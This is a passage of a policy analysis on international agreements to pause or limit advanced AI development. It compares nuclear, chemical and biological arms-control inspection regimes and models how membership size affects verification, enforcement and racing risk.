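These times assume that the outsider has enough engineers and electricity, that it puts all its chips into one project, and that the trends continue. Still, the first column fits Scher and colleagues' estimate that the next actor would undermine a halt by the United States and China within a couple of years.

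Adding the right state can extend the pause much more than adding many others. If the United States and its allies stopped without China, China would be the outsider and might already have enough compute. In that case, the table does not apply, and the delay depends on how far behind China's developers are. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in a year. If China joined, the group's concern would shift to the next country outside the agreement.

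The same formula can be used to decide which states to include. For a three-year pause, the group needs every state that could catch up within three years. If outsiders can keep buying chips, that includes any state with more than 1/420 of the necessary compute. If the necessary compute is 100,000 H100s, the threshold is about 240, which a great many states could afford. If the group stops outsiders from buying chips, the threshold rises to about 3,700 H100s, and far fewer states exceed it.

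Supporters of a halt therefore argue that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could succeed without every state joining. Its control would have to be tight, because an outsider that smuggled in or rented chips would move from the second column of times back towards the first. The coalition would also have to maintain that control for years, while every supplier had customers willing to pay more.

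Whether the members could restart in time depends on how early they noticed an outsider catching up. They would still have their engineers and most of the world's chips, so an outsider that had only just caught up might not stay ahead for long. But an outsider has not agreed to declare its data centres or admit inspectors, so the group would have to follow its progress with satellites, spies and trade records. Satellites easily miss small sites, which become more useful as algorithms improve.

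## Near-universal agreements: handing inspection to an international body

A small group of states has to monitor a capable non-member from a distance. A near-universal agreement would bring in most such states, which would then have to declare their data centres and admit inspectors. But it would be impractical for all 190 parties to inspect one another. There would be almost 36,000 pairings of inspecting and inspected states, and most governments have nobody qualified to do the work. The large arms-control treaties with routine inspections have therefore given the job to a standing international inspectorate.

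### Why large memberships delegate

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjecture that institutions become more centralised as membership grows, because one body can collect information once, while pairs of states would have to collect it many times over. They also expect each state to have less control as membership grows, because a body that any one of 190 members could block would rarely decide anything.

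In their framework, "number" covers both how many states take part and how unequal they are, and they expect the states that contribute most to keep the most control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fits this description, since the states most advanced in nuclear technology always have seats on its 35-state board. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it, whereas either side could block any decision in New START's two-state commission.

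Koremenos and colleagues also conjecture that the stronger the temptation to cheat, the more selective states should be about whom they admit, which favours small memberships. If advanced AI gives a decisive advantage, that temptation is strong. Their conjectures therefore help to predict what a near-universal AI agreement would look like, but give little reason to expect one.

Governments also have grounds to distrust an inspectorate, because it may leak their information. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN inspection team in Iraq, to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A leak would be worse for AI than for nuclear weapons, because anyone who copies a model has the model itself, whereas an inspector who learns how a warhead is built still needs plutonium to make one.

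An inspectorate that keeps its information confidential may be too opaque for its members to trust. The IAEA keeps what it learns about each state's nuclear sites confidential, so the other members see its conclusions but little of the evidence. Russia and several other states objected when the agency began to adjust its inspections to each state's circumstances, partly because they could not tell how it would use intelligence from other governments. The agency responded with a long explanatory document in 2014, and the IAEA reported in 2025 that members were still welcoming those clarifications in their resolutions a decade later.

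Easing one of these worries worsens the other, because an agency that shows members more of its evidence reveals more about the state it inspected. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would ease both, since only a test result would leave the building. But 190 governments would have to trust the equipment inside, and most lack the engineers to examine it.

### Four treaties compared

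Four near-universal arms-control regimes have dealt with inspection in very different ways. The figures below are approximate and come from recent years.

| Regime | States | Staff | Yearly budget | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | 191 with agreements in force | 900 in the safeguards department | €160 million for safeguards | Over 3,000 visits to more than 1,300 facilities in 2024 |
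| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | 500 | €80 million | 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 190 | 4 | $2 million | None |
| Nuclear test ban | 187 signed, 178 ratified | 300 | $130 million | 300 monitoring stations, but no inspections yet |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The state declares what it has, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare its records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. If inspectors visited the 391 AI facilities projected for 2030 as often as the IAEA visits nuclear ones, they would make about 900 visits a year. At the IAEA's average cost per visit, including its headquarters and laboratories, these would cost about €50 million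 a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of one large data centre.

The IAEA also has a definite target, which is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, within about a month if the material is ready for use in a bomb. An AI inspectorate would need its own threshold, measured in compute, and its own deadline. The compute threshold would keep falling as algorithms improved, whereas the plutonium figure has lasted for decades because it depends on physics. The deadline might shrink too, as the response window does in Gan's model.

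For a long time the IAEA checked only declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a nuclear centre the agency had been visiting. The agency's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the agency holds that it can give credible assurances about undeclared material only where a state has accepted both this protocol and ordinary safeguards. It currently gives that assurance for fewer than half of the states it covers.

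The states with the most nuclear weapons have the lightest checks. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States place civilian facilities under safeguards voluntarily, and the IAEA's conclusions about these states cover only "selected facilities". If an AI agreement similarly exempted the United States and China, its inspectors could not check 78% of projected AI capacity.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for AI because it has the same rules for everyone and most of the sites its inspectors now visit belong to private firms. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few states that have not joined. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the parties destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, a process that finished in 2023. They also make 240 visits a year to chemical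 plants, enough to cover about 5% of the roughly 5,000 plants, though those that handle the most dangerous chemicals get more attention.

The convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. A council of 41 states can cancel the request as frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host then has up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to let them into the site. The host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying. This is called managed access, and it is a compromise between transparency and security.

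The same timetable would work poorly for AI. Chemical traces often survive for 108 hours, but an operator could wipe every disk in a data centre in that time. Challenge inspections for AI would therefore depend on records that the hardware had already made and that the operator could not alter.

No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, might find nothing, and might face a demand in return. American law also weakens the right by allowing the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but OPCW investigators later examined attacks there and concluded, without a challenge inspection, that its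 air force had used sarin in 2017.

Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no inspectors. After it took effect, the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its extent from defectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Parties are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but only about half do so. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it for an investigation.

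Biological weapons are hard to inspect for because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, the sites can be small, and anyone with a sample can grow more. AI is already dual-use in the same way, since the same chips can run permitted or prohibited work. As the compute needed for a violation falls, the sites to inspect will also get smaller, and a stolen model is even easier to copy than a microbe. Nuclear safeguards are the better guide while violations need giant data centres, but the Biological Weapons Convention may become the better guide later.

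The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working monitoring system and 178 ratifications, but it is not legally in force. It cannot take effect until all of 44 named states, which had nuclear reactors or research facilities in the 1990s, ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

The signatories nevertheless pay for about 300 stations that monitor shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. These stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The organisation that runs them sends the raw data to every signatory that wants it, so a doubtful government can do its own analysis. This largely removes the worry about opacity. The organisation can share the data because seismic readings reveal little secret information. The stations may miss very small tests, and on-site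 inspections to settle a doubtful case cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

States could copy part of this for AI before they agree on any limits, by sharing chip sales, customs records and satellite images of data centres, none of which reveals what a model can do. But unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run doesn't send out waves that other states can detect without permission. Shared data could therefore point to a large data centre but would not show what its chips were doing.

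### Sparing states that have little to inspect

More than half of the states under nuclear safeguards have almost nothing to inspect. The IAEA deals with them through the small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the agreement's procedures. A state qualifies if its nuclear material is below set limits, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium or one kilogram of plutonium.

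The original version, from the 1970s, required too little of these states. They did not have to give the agency a list of their nuclear material, and inspectors had no routine way to confirm that a state still qualified. A state building a reactor did not have to tell the agency until six months before nuclear material arrived. Saudi Arabia built a small research reactor under this version before giving up the protocol at the end of 2024.

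In 2005 the board tightened the terms. Under the revised text, a state must supply an initial inventory, report plans for a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and admit inspectors if the IAEA asks. A state that already has a facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies. By June 2025, 86 states were on the revised text. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw conclusions for 175. The other 15 were still on the old text. In its 2025 report to members, the IAEA explained that it could no longer draw conclusions for such states because the old text limits what it can check.

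An AI agreement could work the same way. For example, a state with no more than 1,000 H100s in total and no large data centre might only have to file an inventory, open its customs records, announce new facilities in advance and admit inspectors on request. The inspectorate could then concentrate on the capable states.

Inspectors would have less warning than they get for a reactor, which takes years to build. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 H100s in Memphis in about four months, so even a state that reported such a site as soon as it decided to build could have it running within months. The limit of 1,000 would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a violation fell threefold a year, a limit of 1,000 that reflected today's risk would have to drop to 37 after three years to remain equivalent. The inspectorate would need the authority to lower the limit without asking 190 parliaments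 to approve a new treaty each time. It would also have to count the compute that a state's companies rent abroad.

### Whom should the inspectorate check?

The inspectorate could send its own people into data centres, which is direct verification, or check that national regulators are doing their job, which is indirect verification. The IAEA combines the two. Each state must keep accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency checks those accounts. In the European Union it works alongside the EU's own inspectors, and in Argentina and Brazil it works alongside an inspectorate the two countries share.

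Civil aviation relies much more on the indirect form. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' safety regulators, which in turn oversee the airlines. Regulators also accept one another's certificates, which saves much work but can spread one regulator's mistake around the world. Most countries relied on the American certificate for Boeing's 737 MAX, and American officials had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Similarly, if one country's AI institute tested a model badly and 189 others accepted the result, they would all be relying on the same faulty test.

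In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version for civilian AI called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify whole countries that had adequate laws and regulators. Members could then refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell chips to them. The organisation would make at most about 190 decisions, however many companies and data centres there were. But a single decision per country is crude, because a certified country could still contain a reckless company. It would also be politically difficult to withdraw certification from a country with most of the world's AI capacity.

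Peer review, in which officials from some member states assess another, needs the smallest permanent staff. The best-known example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. It has about 40 members, but with its regional partners it covers more than 200 jurisdictions. A team of officials studies a country's laws, spends a few weeks there interviewing regulators and banks, and grades the country. Other members discuss the team's draft report before the FATF publishes it. The FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks become more careful about dealing with them.

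Peer reviewers can find out whether a law exists and is enforced, but they are much less likely to uncover what a company or government is hiding. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, much of it suspicious. Estonia underwent peer review during those years, but a whistleblower and journalists exposed the scandal.

| Method | What it would reveal about AI | What it would probably miss |
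|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | Chips and computations at the sites inspectors visit | Undeclared sites, and anything the host keeps covered |
| Indirect verification | Whether a regulator has the staff, records and powers to check companies | Cheating by the government, or errors in the regulator's own tests |
| Jurisdictional certification | Whether a whole country meets minimum standards | A single dangerous project in a certified country |
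| Peer review | Gaps in laws and weak enforcement | Secret projects, and changes between reviews |

Which verification method is good enough depends on whom the parties distrust. If they want companies everywhere to test their models, indirect methods may be enough, because most governments share that aim. More countries also now have policies that an auditor could examine. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* lists new frontier-risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance in the EU and India. But if the parties fear a secret government project, a report by that government's own regulator provides very little assurance, so outsiders have to inspect.

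### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict unsafe systems. UN secretary-general António Guterres welcomed the general idea a few weeks later but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency.

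Belfield bases a similar proposal on domestic regulation. Governments had already begun to expect developers to report and test training runs larger than $10^{26}$ operations, and an international agency could use these national systems. The agency's leverage would come from the chip-supply agreement described earlier.

The IAEA took time to become useful. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but most states did not have to place all their nuclear material under its safeguards until after the NPT took effect in 1970. States that accepted safeguards could also get help with nuclear energy. An AI agency that offered only inspections would give most states little reason to join. Access to chips or advanced models might be a comparable reward, but any reward of this kind also increases the number of states capable of violating the agreement.

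### A conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would leave most AI development alone. A developer that used more than a certain amount of training compute would have to pass audits of its model, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

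The choice of threshold would largely determine how many states had anything to inspect. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collect from other proposals differ by a factor of 10,000. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would regulate models above $10^{21}$ operations, while the threshold is $10^{23}$ in a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, $10^{24}$ in a proposal by Trager and colleagues, and $10^{25}$ in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Existing laws have generally set higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses $10^{25}$, and a since-revoked order by President Biden used $10^{26}$.

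An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly $10^{21}$ operations in a month, so the thresholds convert easily into machines.

| Training threshold (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in a month | Proposed or used by |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 1 | Miotti and Wasil |
| $10^{23}$ | 100 | Bilge |
| $10^{24}$ | 1,000 | Trager and colleagues |
| $10^{25}$ | 10,000 | PauseAI; EU AI Act |
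| $10^{26}$ | 100,000 | Biden's order |

With a threshold at the top of this range, only a few states would have anything to inspect, and satellites could find most of the sites. A lower threshold leaves a wider margin of safety as algorithms improve, but at the bottom of the range, one chip in a university basement would be enough to meet it, and nearly every state would need inspectors.

Some of these proposals add higher tiers. In Bilge's draft, only a joint international laboratory could train models above $10^{23}$ operations, and nobody could go beyond $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. A joint laboratory would simplify the search, because any other project above the lower limit would be a violation whatever its purpose.

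All the thresholds would need regular updates. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year to review theirs, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend a review every couple of months. An annual meeting of 190 governments is routine, but that many governments could hardly renegotiate a technical limit six times a year. They would probably have to delegate the updates along with the inspections, which fits the prediction that larger memberships leave each state with less control.

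A pause also depends on tests that are still unreliable. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe two responses. The researcher Luca Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps novices make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. When many governments are involved, one influential state can keep a project going by disputing the evidence if the inspectorate has to prove danger. If the developer has to prove safety, a dispute stops the project, so a rival could raise one to delay a competitor.

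The network would also have to decide whether foreign institutes could halt an American model over the American institute's objection. If they could not, the United States would in effect audit itself. The present network does not include China, so the Chinese government would give its verdicts little weight until China joined or helped set up a new network.

### What governments have agreed so far

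The most ambitious legal text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Each party must set up its own oversight body and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. But it excludes national defence, allows an exemption for national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. An agreement against secret military projects or dangerous training runs would have to cover these areas.

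The United Nations has set up an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel publishes assessments of AI's capabilities and risks. It has no inspectors and its mandate excludes military AI, but it could help states agree on a threshold, which is partly a scientific question. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. In July, when the UN had scheduled the first dialogue, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two leading AI powers moving further apart.

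Ministers from the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes both of those powers, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said the US would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The ministers then called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while leaving room for international discussions. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, hailed a "historic moment of unity" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*).

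The ministers' statement creates no checks on states. It encourages members to improve the measurement of AI systems and to share non-sensitive data on production capacity, which might one day help with testing models and counting chips. However, the sharing is voluntary, and its stated purpose is to prevent shortages.

Britain wants to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed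 international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The third guardrail comes closest to verification, but it concerns checks on companies. Burnham's office did not explain who would check governments, or whether one country's experts could examine another country's developers. The offer to share the institute's expertise with other states could still be useful, because indirect verification needs competent regulators, which many countries lack.

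Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. The distribution of hardware supports this, since an agreement joined by every other country would cover only about 22% of projected AI capacity. Both countries are members of the G20, which works by consensus, so Britain would have to persuade the United States to accept in 2027 much of what it campaigned against in September 2026.

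No broad AI agreement has so far included verification of states. The small agreements have none either, so this does not show that governments gave up verification to get more signatures. Still, including more states could make verification harder to obtain. The more governments take part, the more likely it is that one of them opposes inspections, and Chatham House warns that consensus talks at the UN risk sinking to the lowest common denominator.

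The Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that a treaty can have both near-universal membership and strong inspections. About 40 states negotiated its text, including the inspection rules, and then opened it to all other states, which could join only if they accepted inspections. The nuclear regime also combines wide membership with inspections, but it applies lighter checks to the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which have the most to hide. The United States and China may demand similar treatment in an AI treaty, and granting it would keep inspectors from seeing most of what they need to see.

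In a March 2026 paper, Chatham House called coordination on AI close to impossible under present conditions and advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change their minds. The history of the nuclear regime partly supports this, since the IAEA's members agreed to stronger inspections only after the discoveries in Iraq. Even then, they took six years to approve the Additional Protocol, and each state still had to decide whether to accept it.

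## Enforcement: who joins, who punishes and what happens when a state leaves

Even perfect inspections won't deter a state from violating an agreement if it expects the other governments to do nothing about what inspectors find. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *After Detection – What?* in 1961. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, find support for it in the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about.

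An effective response to violations can be routine. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. New rules in 1978 required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Officials could check a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, and a port could punish a ship without waiting for other governments to agree. An AI agreement that let customs officers seize unregistered chips would have both advantages, though it would probably deter smugglers more than governments.

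### From one punisher to many

Two states can answer a violation in kind. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) explains that this works well because the retaliation falls only on the violator. In an agreement among 20 states, retaliation also harms the members that complied. If the United States answered a Chinese violation by restarting its own AI programme, the other 18 members would face the added danger too, and some might restart theirs.

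Oye gives two further reasons why cooperation is harder with more states. Negotiators need more time and information to find terms that suit everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot control its own agencies.

The economist Mancur Olson made the underlying argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone shares a benefit, each member of a large group is tempted to leave the work of providing it to others. Punishment is such a benefit, because the punisher bears the burden while every member gains from the deterrence. In 1985, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane concluded that reciprocity works only if states can identify violators, aim retaliation at them, and have enough reason to carry it out. These conditions are harder to meet when more states are involved.

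A simple model, the volunteer's dilemma, gives a sense of how much harder enforcement gets with more states. Suppose that a state loses 2 units by punishing a violator, and that every other member gains 5 if at least one of them does it. A single victim will always punish. If several states could punish but cannot coordinate, each sometimes holds back in the hope that another will act. In equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is 16% with two possible punishers, 29% with four and 38% with 19.

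But a larger agreement also has more members that can impose sanctions. If a violator gains 10 from cheating and each partner can make it lose 1 by cutting off trade, any 11 of the 19 partners in a 20-state agreement can deter it, which the single partner in a bilateral agreement cannot do. Pahre (1994), in *Multilateral Cooperation in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the consensus that two-party cooperation is easier and argues that a multilateral agreement may achieve what an equivalent series of bilateral ones cannot.

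Whether the extra states help therefore depends on coordination. A treaty can specify who responds and how, so that no member can wait for the others to act. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) adds that members often have different information about a violation and so disagree about how to punish it. A formal procedure for settling disputes can give them a single verdict and penalty. Members might impose a fine or withhold benefits under another agreement, which would be much safer than responding to forbidden AI research by doing the same research.

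### Who joins

No outside authority can force a state to join a treaty or comply with it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked which agreements states would uphold out of self-interest. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) presents a later version of the analysis that requires only simple arithmetic.

Suppose each of 20 states can pay a cost $c$ of 2.5 to give every state, itself included, a benefit $b$ of 1. No state will do this alone, since it would pay 2.5 to get 1. Two states acting together would each lose 0.5. Three would each gain

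$$3 \times 1 - 2.5 = 0.5$$

so three is the smallest group worth forming. In general, it is the smallest $k$ for which $kb$ is at least $c$.

A group of three is also the largest stable group. If one of the three left, the other two would give up, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. In a group of four, a state that left would get 3 instead of 1.5, because the other three would carry on without it. Members of every larger group have the same incentive to leave, so 17 states stay outside and get 3 each, six times as much as each member. If all 20 took part, each would get 17.5.

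A higher cost produces a larger membership but leaves less to gain:

| Cost to each member | Members | Total gain to all 20 states | Total gain if all 20 took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 52.5 | 350 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 105 | 210 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

All countries join an agreement only when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. Barrett concludes that countries are least able to sustain cooperation when they need it most.

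Requiring all 20 states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect would not stop one from holding out. The other 19 could still gain 16.5 each by going ahead, so the holdout would expect them to change the rule, and would then gain 19 without taking on any obligations. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) lets states choose the required number themselves, and finds that they settle on a rule that sustains a partial coalition. The nuclear test ban treaty has a strict ratification rule, but its signatories run the monitoring stations without waiting for it to take effect.

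The model treats all states as identical, which Barrett admits they are not. It also assumes that states can see what the others do. If they can, a treaty that gives states enough reason to stay also gives them enough reason to comply, because a state that cheats can do no more harm than one that leaves. This seems wrong for AI, where a secret violator may be more dangerous than a state that withdraws openly, because the others don't yet know that they need to respond.

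### When one violator endangers everyone

Barrett's model suits problems where each state's effort adds a little to the total, such as climate change and perhaps safety testing. It does not suit a halt to building superintelligence, because a single violator could defeat it.

Suppose again that 20 states can each pay 2.5, but that every state now gets 20 if all of them comply and nothing if even one does not. Full cooperation is still worth 17.5 to each. This time a state that drops out destroys the benefit for itself as well, so nobody gains by leaving and the agreement needs no punishment. As in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, what each state needs is reassurance. It will comply only if its confidence $q$ in each of the other capable states satisfies

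$$20\,q^{\,m-1} \ge 2.5$$

where $m$ is the number of capable states. With two, it needs to be 12.5% sure of the other. With five it needs to be 59% sure of each, and with 20, 90% sure. States that could not build the technology anyway drop out of the calculation, and it costs nothing to let them benefit without paying.

Every capable state would also have a veto and could demand payment for not using it. In a two-party deal, the other party would pay up to 17.5 to keep that state in the agreement. In a 20-party deal, the other 19 would together pay up to 332.5, and each of them could demand payment in the same way.

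The risk from AI may lie somewhere between these two games. Suppose there are 20 states, each state that races adds an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, and each considers stopping as bad as a rise of five percentage points in that risk. If the other 19 are all racing, a state that stops lowers the total risk by only 1.4 points, so it races too. If no others are racing, stopping lowers the risk by 10 points, so it stops. A state does better to stop when six or fewer of the others are racing. If 13 states had stopped for good, the remaining seven would do better to stop as well. In Barrett's example, by contrast, a coalition of 13 would shrink to three.

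This leaves out any benefit from winning, which would probably be largest when most rivals had stopped. If a state expected to gain more from being the only violator than from mutual restraint, the others would have to deter it, as in Gan's two-country model.

### Races among several teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race for that prize. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The more cautious the winner, the lower the risk of disaster.

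Their equations give the risks below if capability and caution both range from 0 to 1 and each team thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% |

When everyone's capability is known, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the second team allows. That lead averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When nobody knows who is ahead, teams are more careful, because cutting corners might spoil a win they would have had anyway.

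Adding a team sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and considers a rival's safe victory just 10% worse than its own, going from two teams to three lowers the risk slightly, from about 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious. With five teams, the risk rises again to about 40%.

The result about information complicates verification. Inspectors who reassure each state that its rivals are complying may also reveal how close those rivals are in capability, which would make a race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. A device that reported only whether a computation was allowed would avoid this problem.

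Roussel and colleagues find a related effect in their two-state model. Pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions when states are less certain how much capability superintelligence requires, because neither side can be confident of winning. They include only two states because so few have the computing infrastructure and talent to compete. That may be reasonable today, but their model cannot show how a third contender would change the result.

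### Does good compliance mean a good agreement?

States comply with most treaties, usually without much threat of punishment. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that violations mostly come from vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or unexpected social and economic change. On this view, technical help and better procedures improve compliance more than sanctions do.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom think this confuses easy agreements with good behaviour. They imagine a school district's orchestra that switches to easier music and so makes no more mistakes than a rival's, even though the district has cut rehearsals by 75%. A school board member who overlooks the change of music concludes that rehearsals are useless. States also choose what to attempt, and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so high compliance may show only that a treaty requires little of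 them.

They call the missing measure depth, meaning how far a treaty changes what states would have done without it. In their example, two states would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. To sustain a 5% cut, each has to threaten to retaliate for two periods. To sustain the deepest possible cut, about 37%, each has to threaten to retaliate forever. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits.

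The history they review mostly fits the idea that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty the superpowers signed in 1979, was shallow, letting each side increase its total warheads by 50–70%. In the 1990s, members of the World Trade Organization accepted deeper trade commitments along with nearly automatic approval of retaliation, which any accused state had previously been able to block. Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the strength of enforcement across a set of multilateral environmental agreements. This doesn't prove that enforcement makes deep agreements possible, since governments that are serious about a problem might choose both.

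The INF and START I treaties are harder to explain, because they required deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom respond that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have done without the treaties. This argument is more convincing for START I than for the INF Treaty, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Both treaties also had an informal penalty, since either superpower could have rebuilt its missiles.

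A government can keep most of its current international commitments on AI by attending meetings and publishing reports. By this argument, even ten years of such compliance by every government would be little evidence that any of them would obey a cap on training.

States may also have to choose between a broad agreement and a deep one, because a common rule has to be acceptable to the least willing member. Suppose five states would accept up to 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 inspections a year. If all five must accept the same number, they will settle on 10 each, for a total of 50. If only the three most willing take part, they can agree on 30 each, for a total of 90. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many deep agreements have few members, but leave open whether states have to make this choice.

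Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that many problems don't involve this trade-off. It follows from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If each of the five states could accept its own number of inspections, there would be 150 in total, more than either uniform rule allows. An AI agreement could set different terms for states with few chips, which pose little risk. It could not give a capable state a looser limit on dangerous training without defeating its own purpose, so the trade-off would probably remain among capable states.

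### Clubs

States are tempted to stay out of Barrett's coalition because they get its benefits anyway. A club removes the temptation by giving members something that outsiders cannot have. In the example with 20 states, joining leaves a state 1.5 worse off, whatever the size of the group. If members also shared a good worth more than 1.5 to each of them and denied it to outsiders, every state would want to join.

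The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. Its parties restricted trade with non-parties, and Barrett credits these restrictions with deterring states from staying out. But industrial countries wanted to ban the chemicals whatever others did, and most of the cuts came before ratification. The restrictions mainly kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The protocol therefore shows that a club can spread rules its leading members already want, but it is much weaker evidence that a club could make those members accept limits they dislike.

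Advanced chips are the obvious good for an AI club to withhold. Oye points out that an embargo on a critical technology fails if a single supplier keeps selling, whereas a country can win a trade partner by opening its market to just that partner, whatever other countries do. During the Cold War, Japan and most NATO members coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its list of banned goods made clear which exports broke the rules, so members did not punish each other for permitted sales.

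Withholding chips from non-members also costs the club's suppliers money, especially at the start, when the club is small. If three of 20 states belong, the suppliers give up 17 foreign markets, compared with one if 19 belong. The threat to withhold chips is therefore least credible when the club most needs new members.

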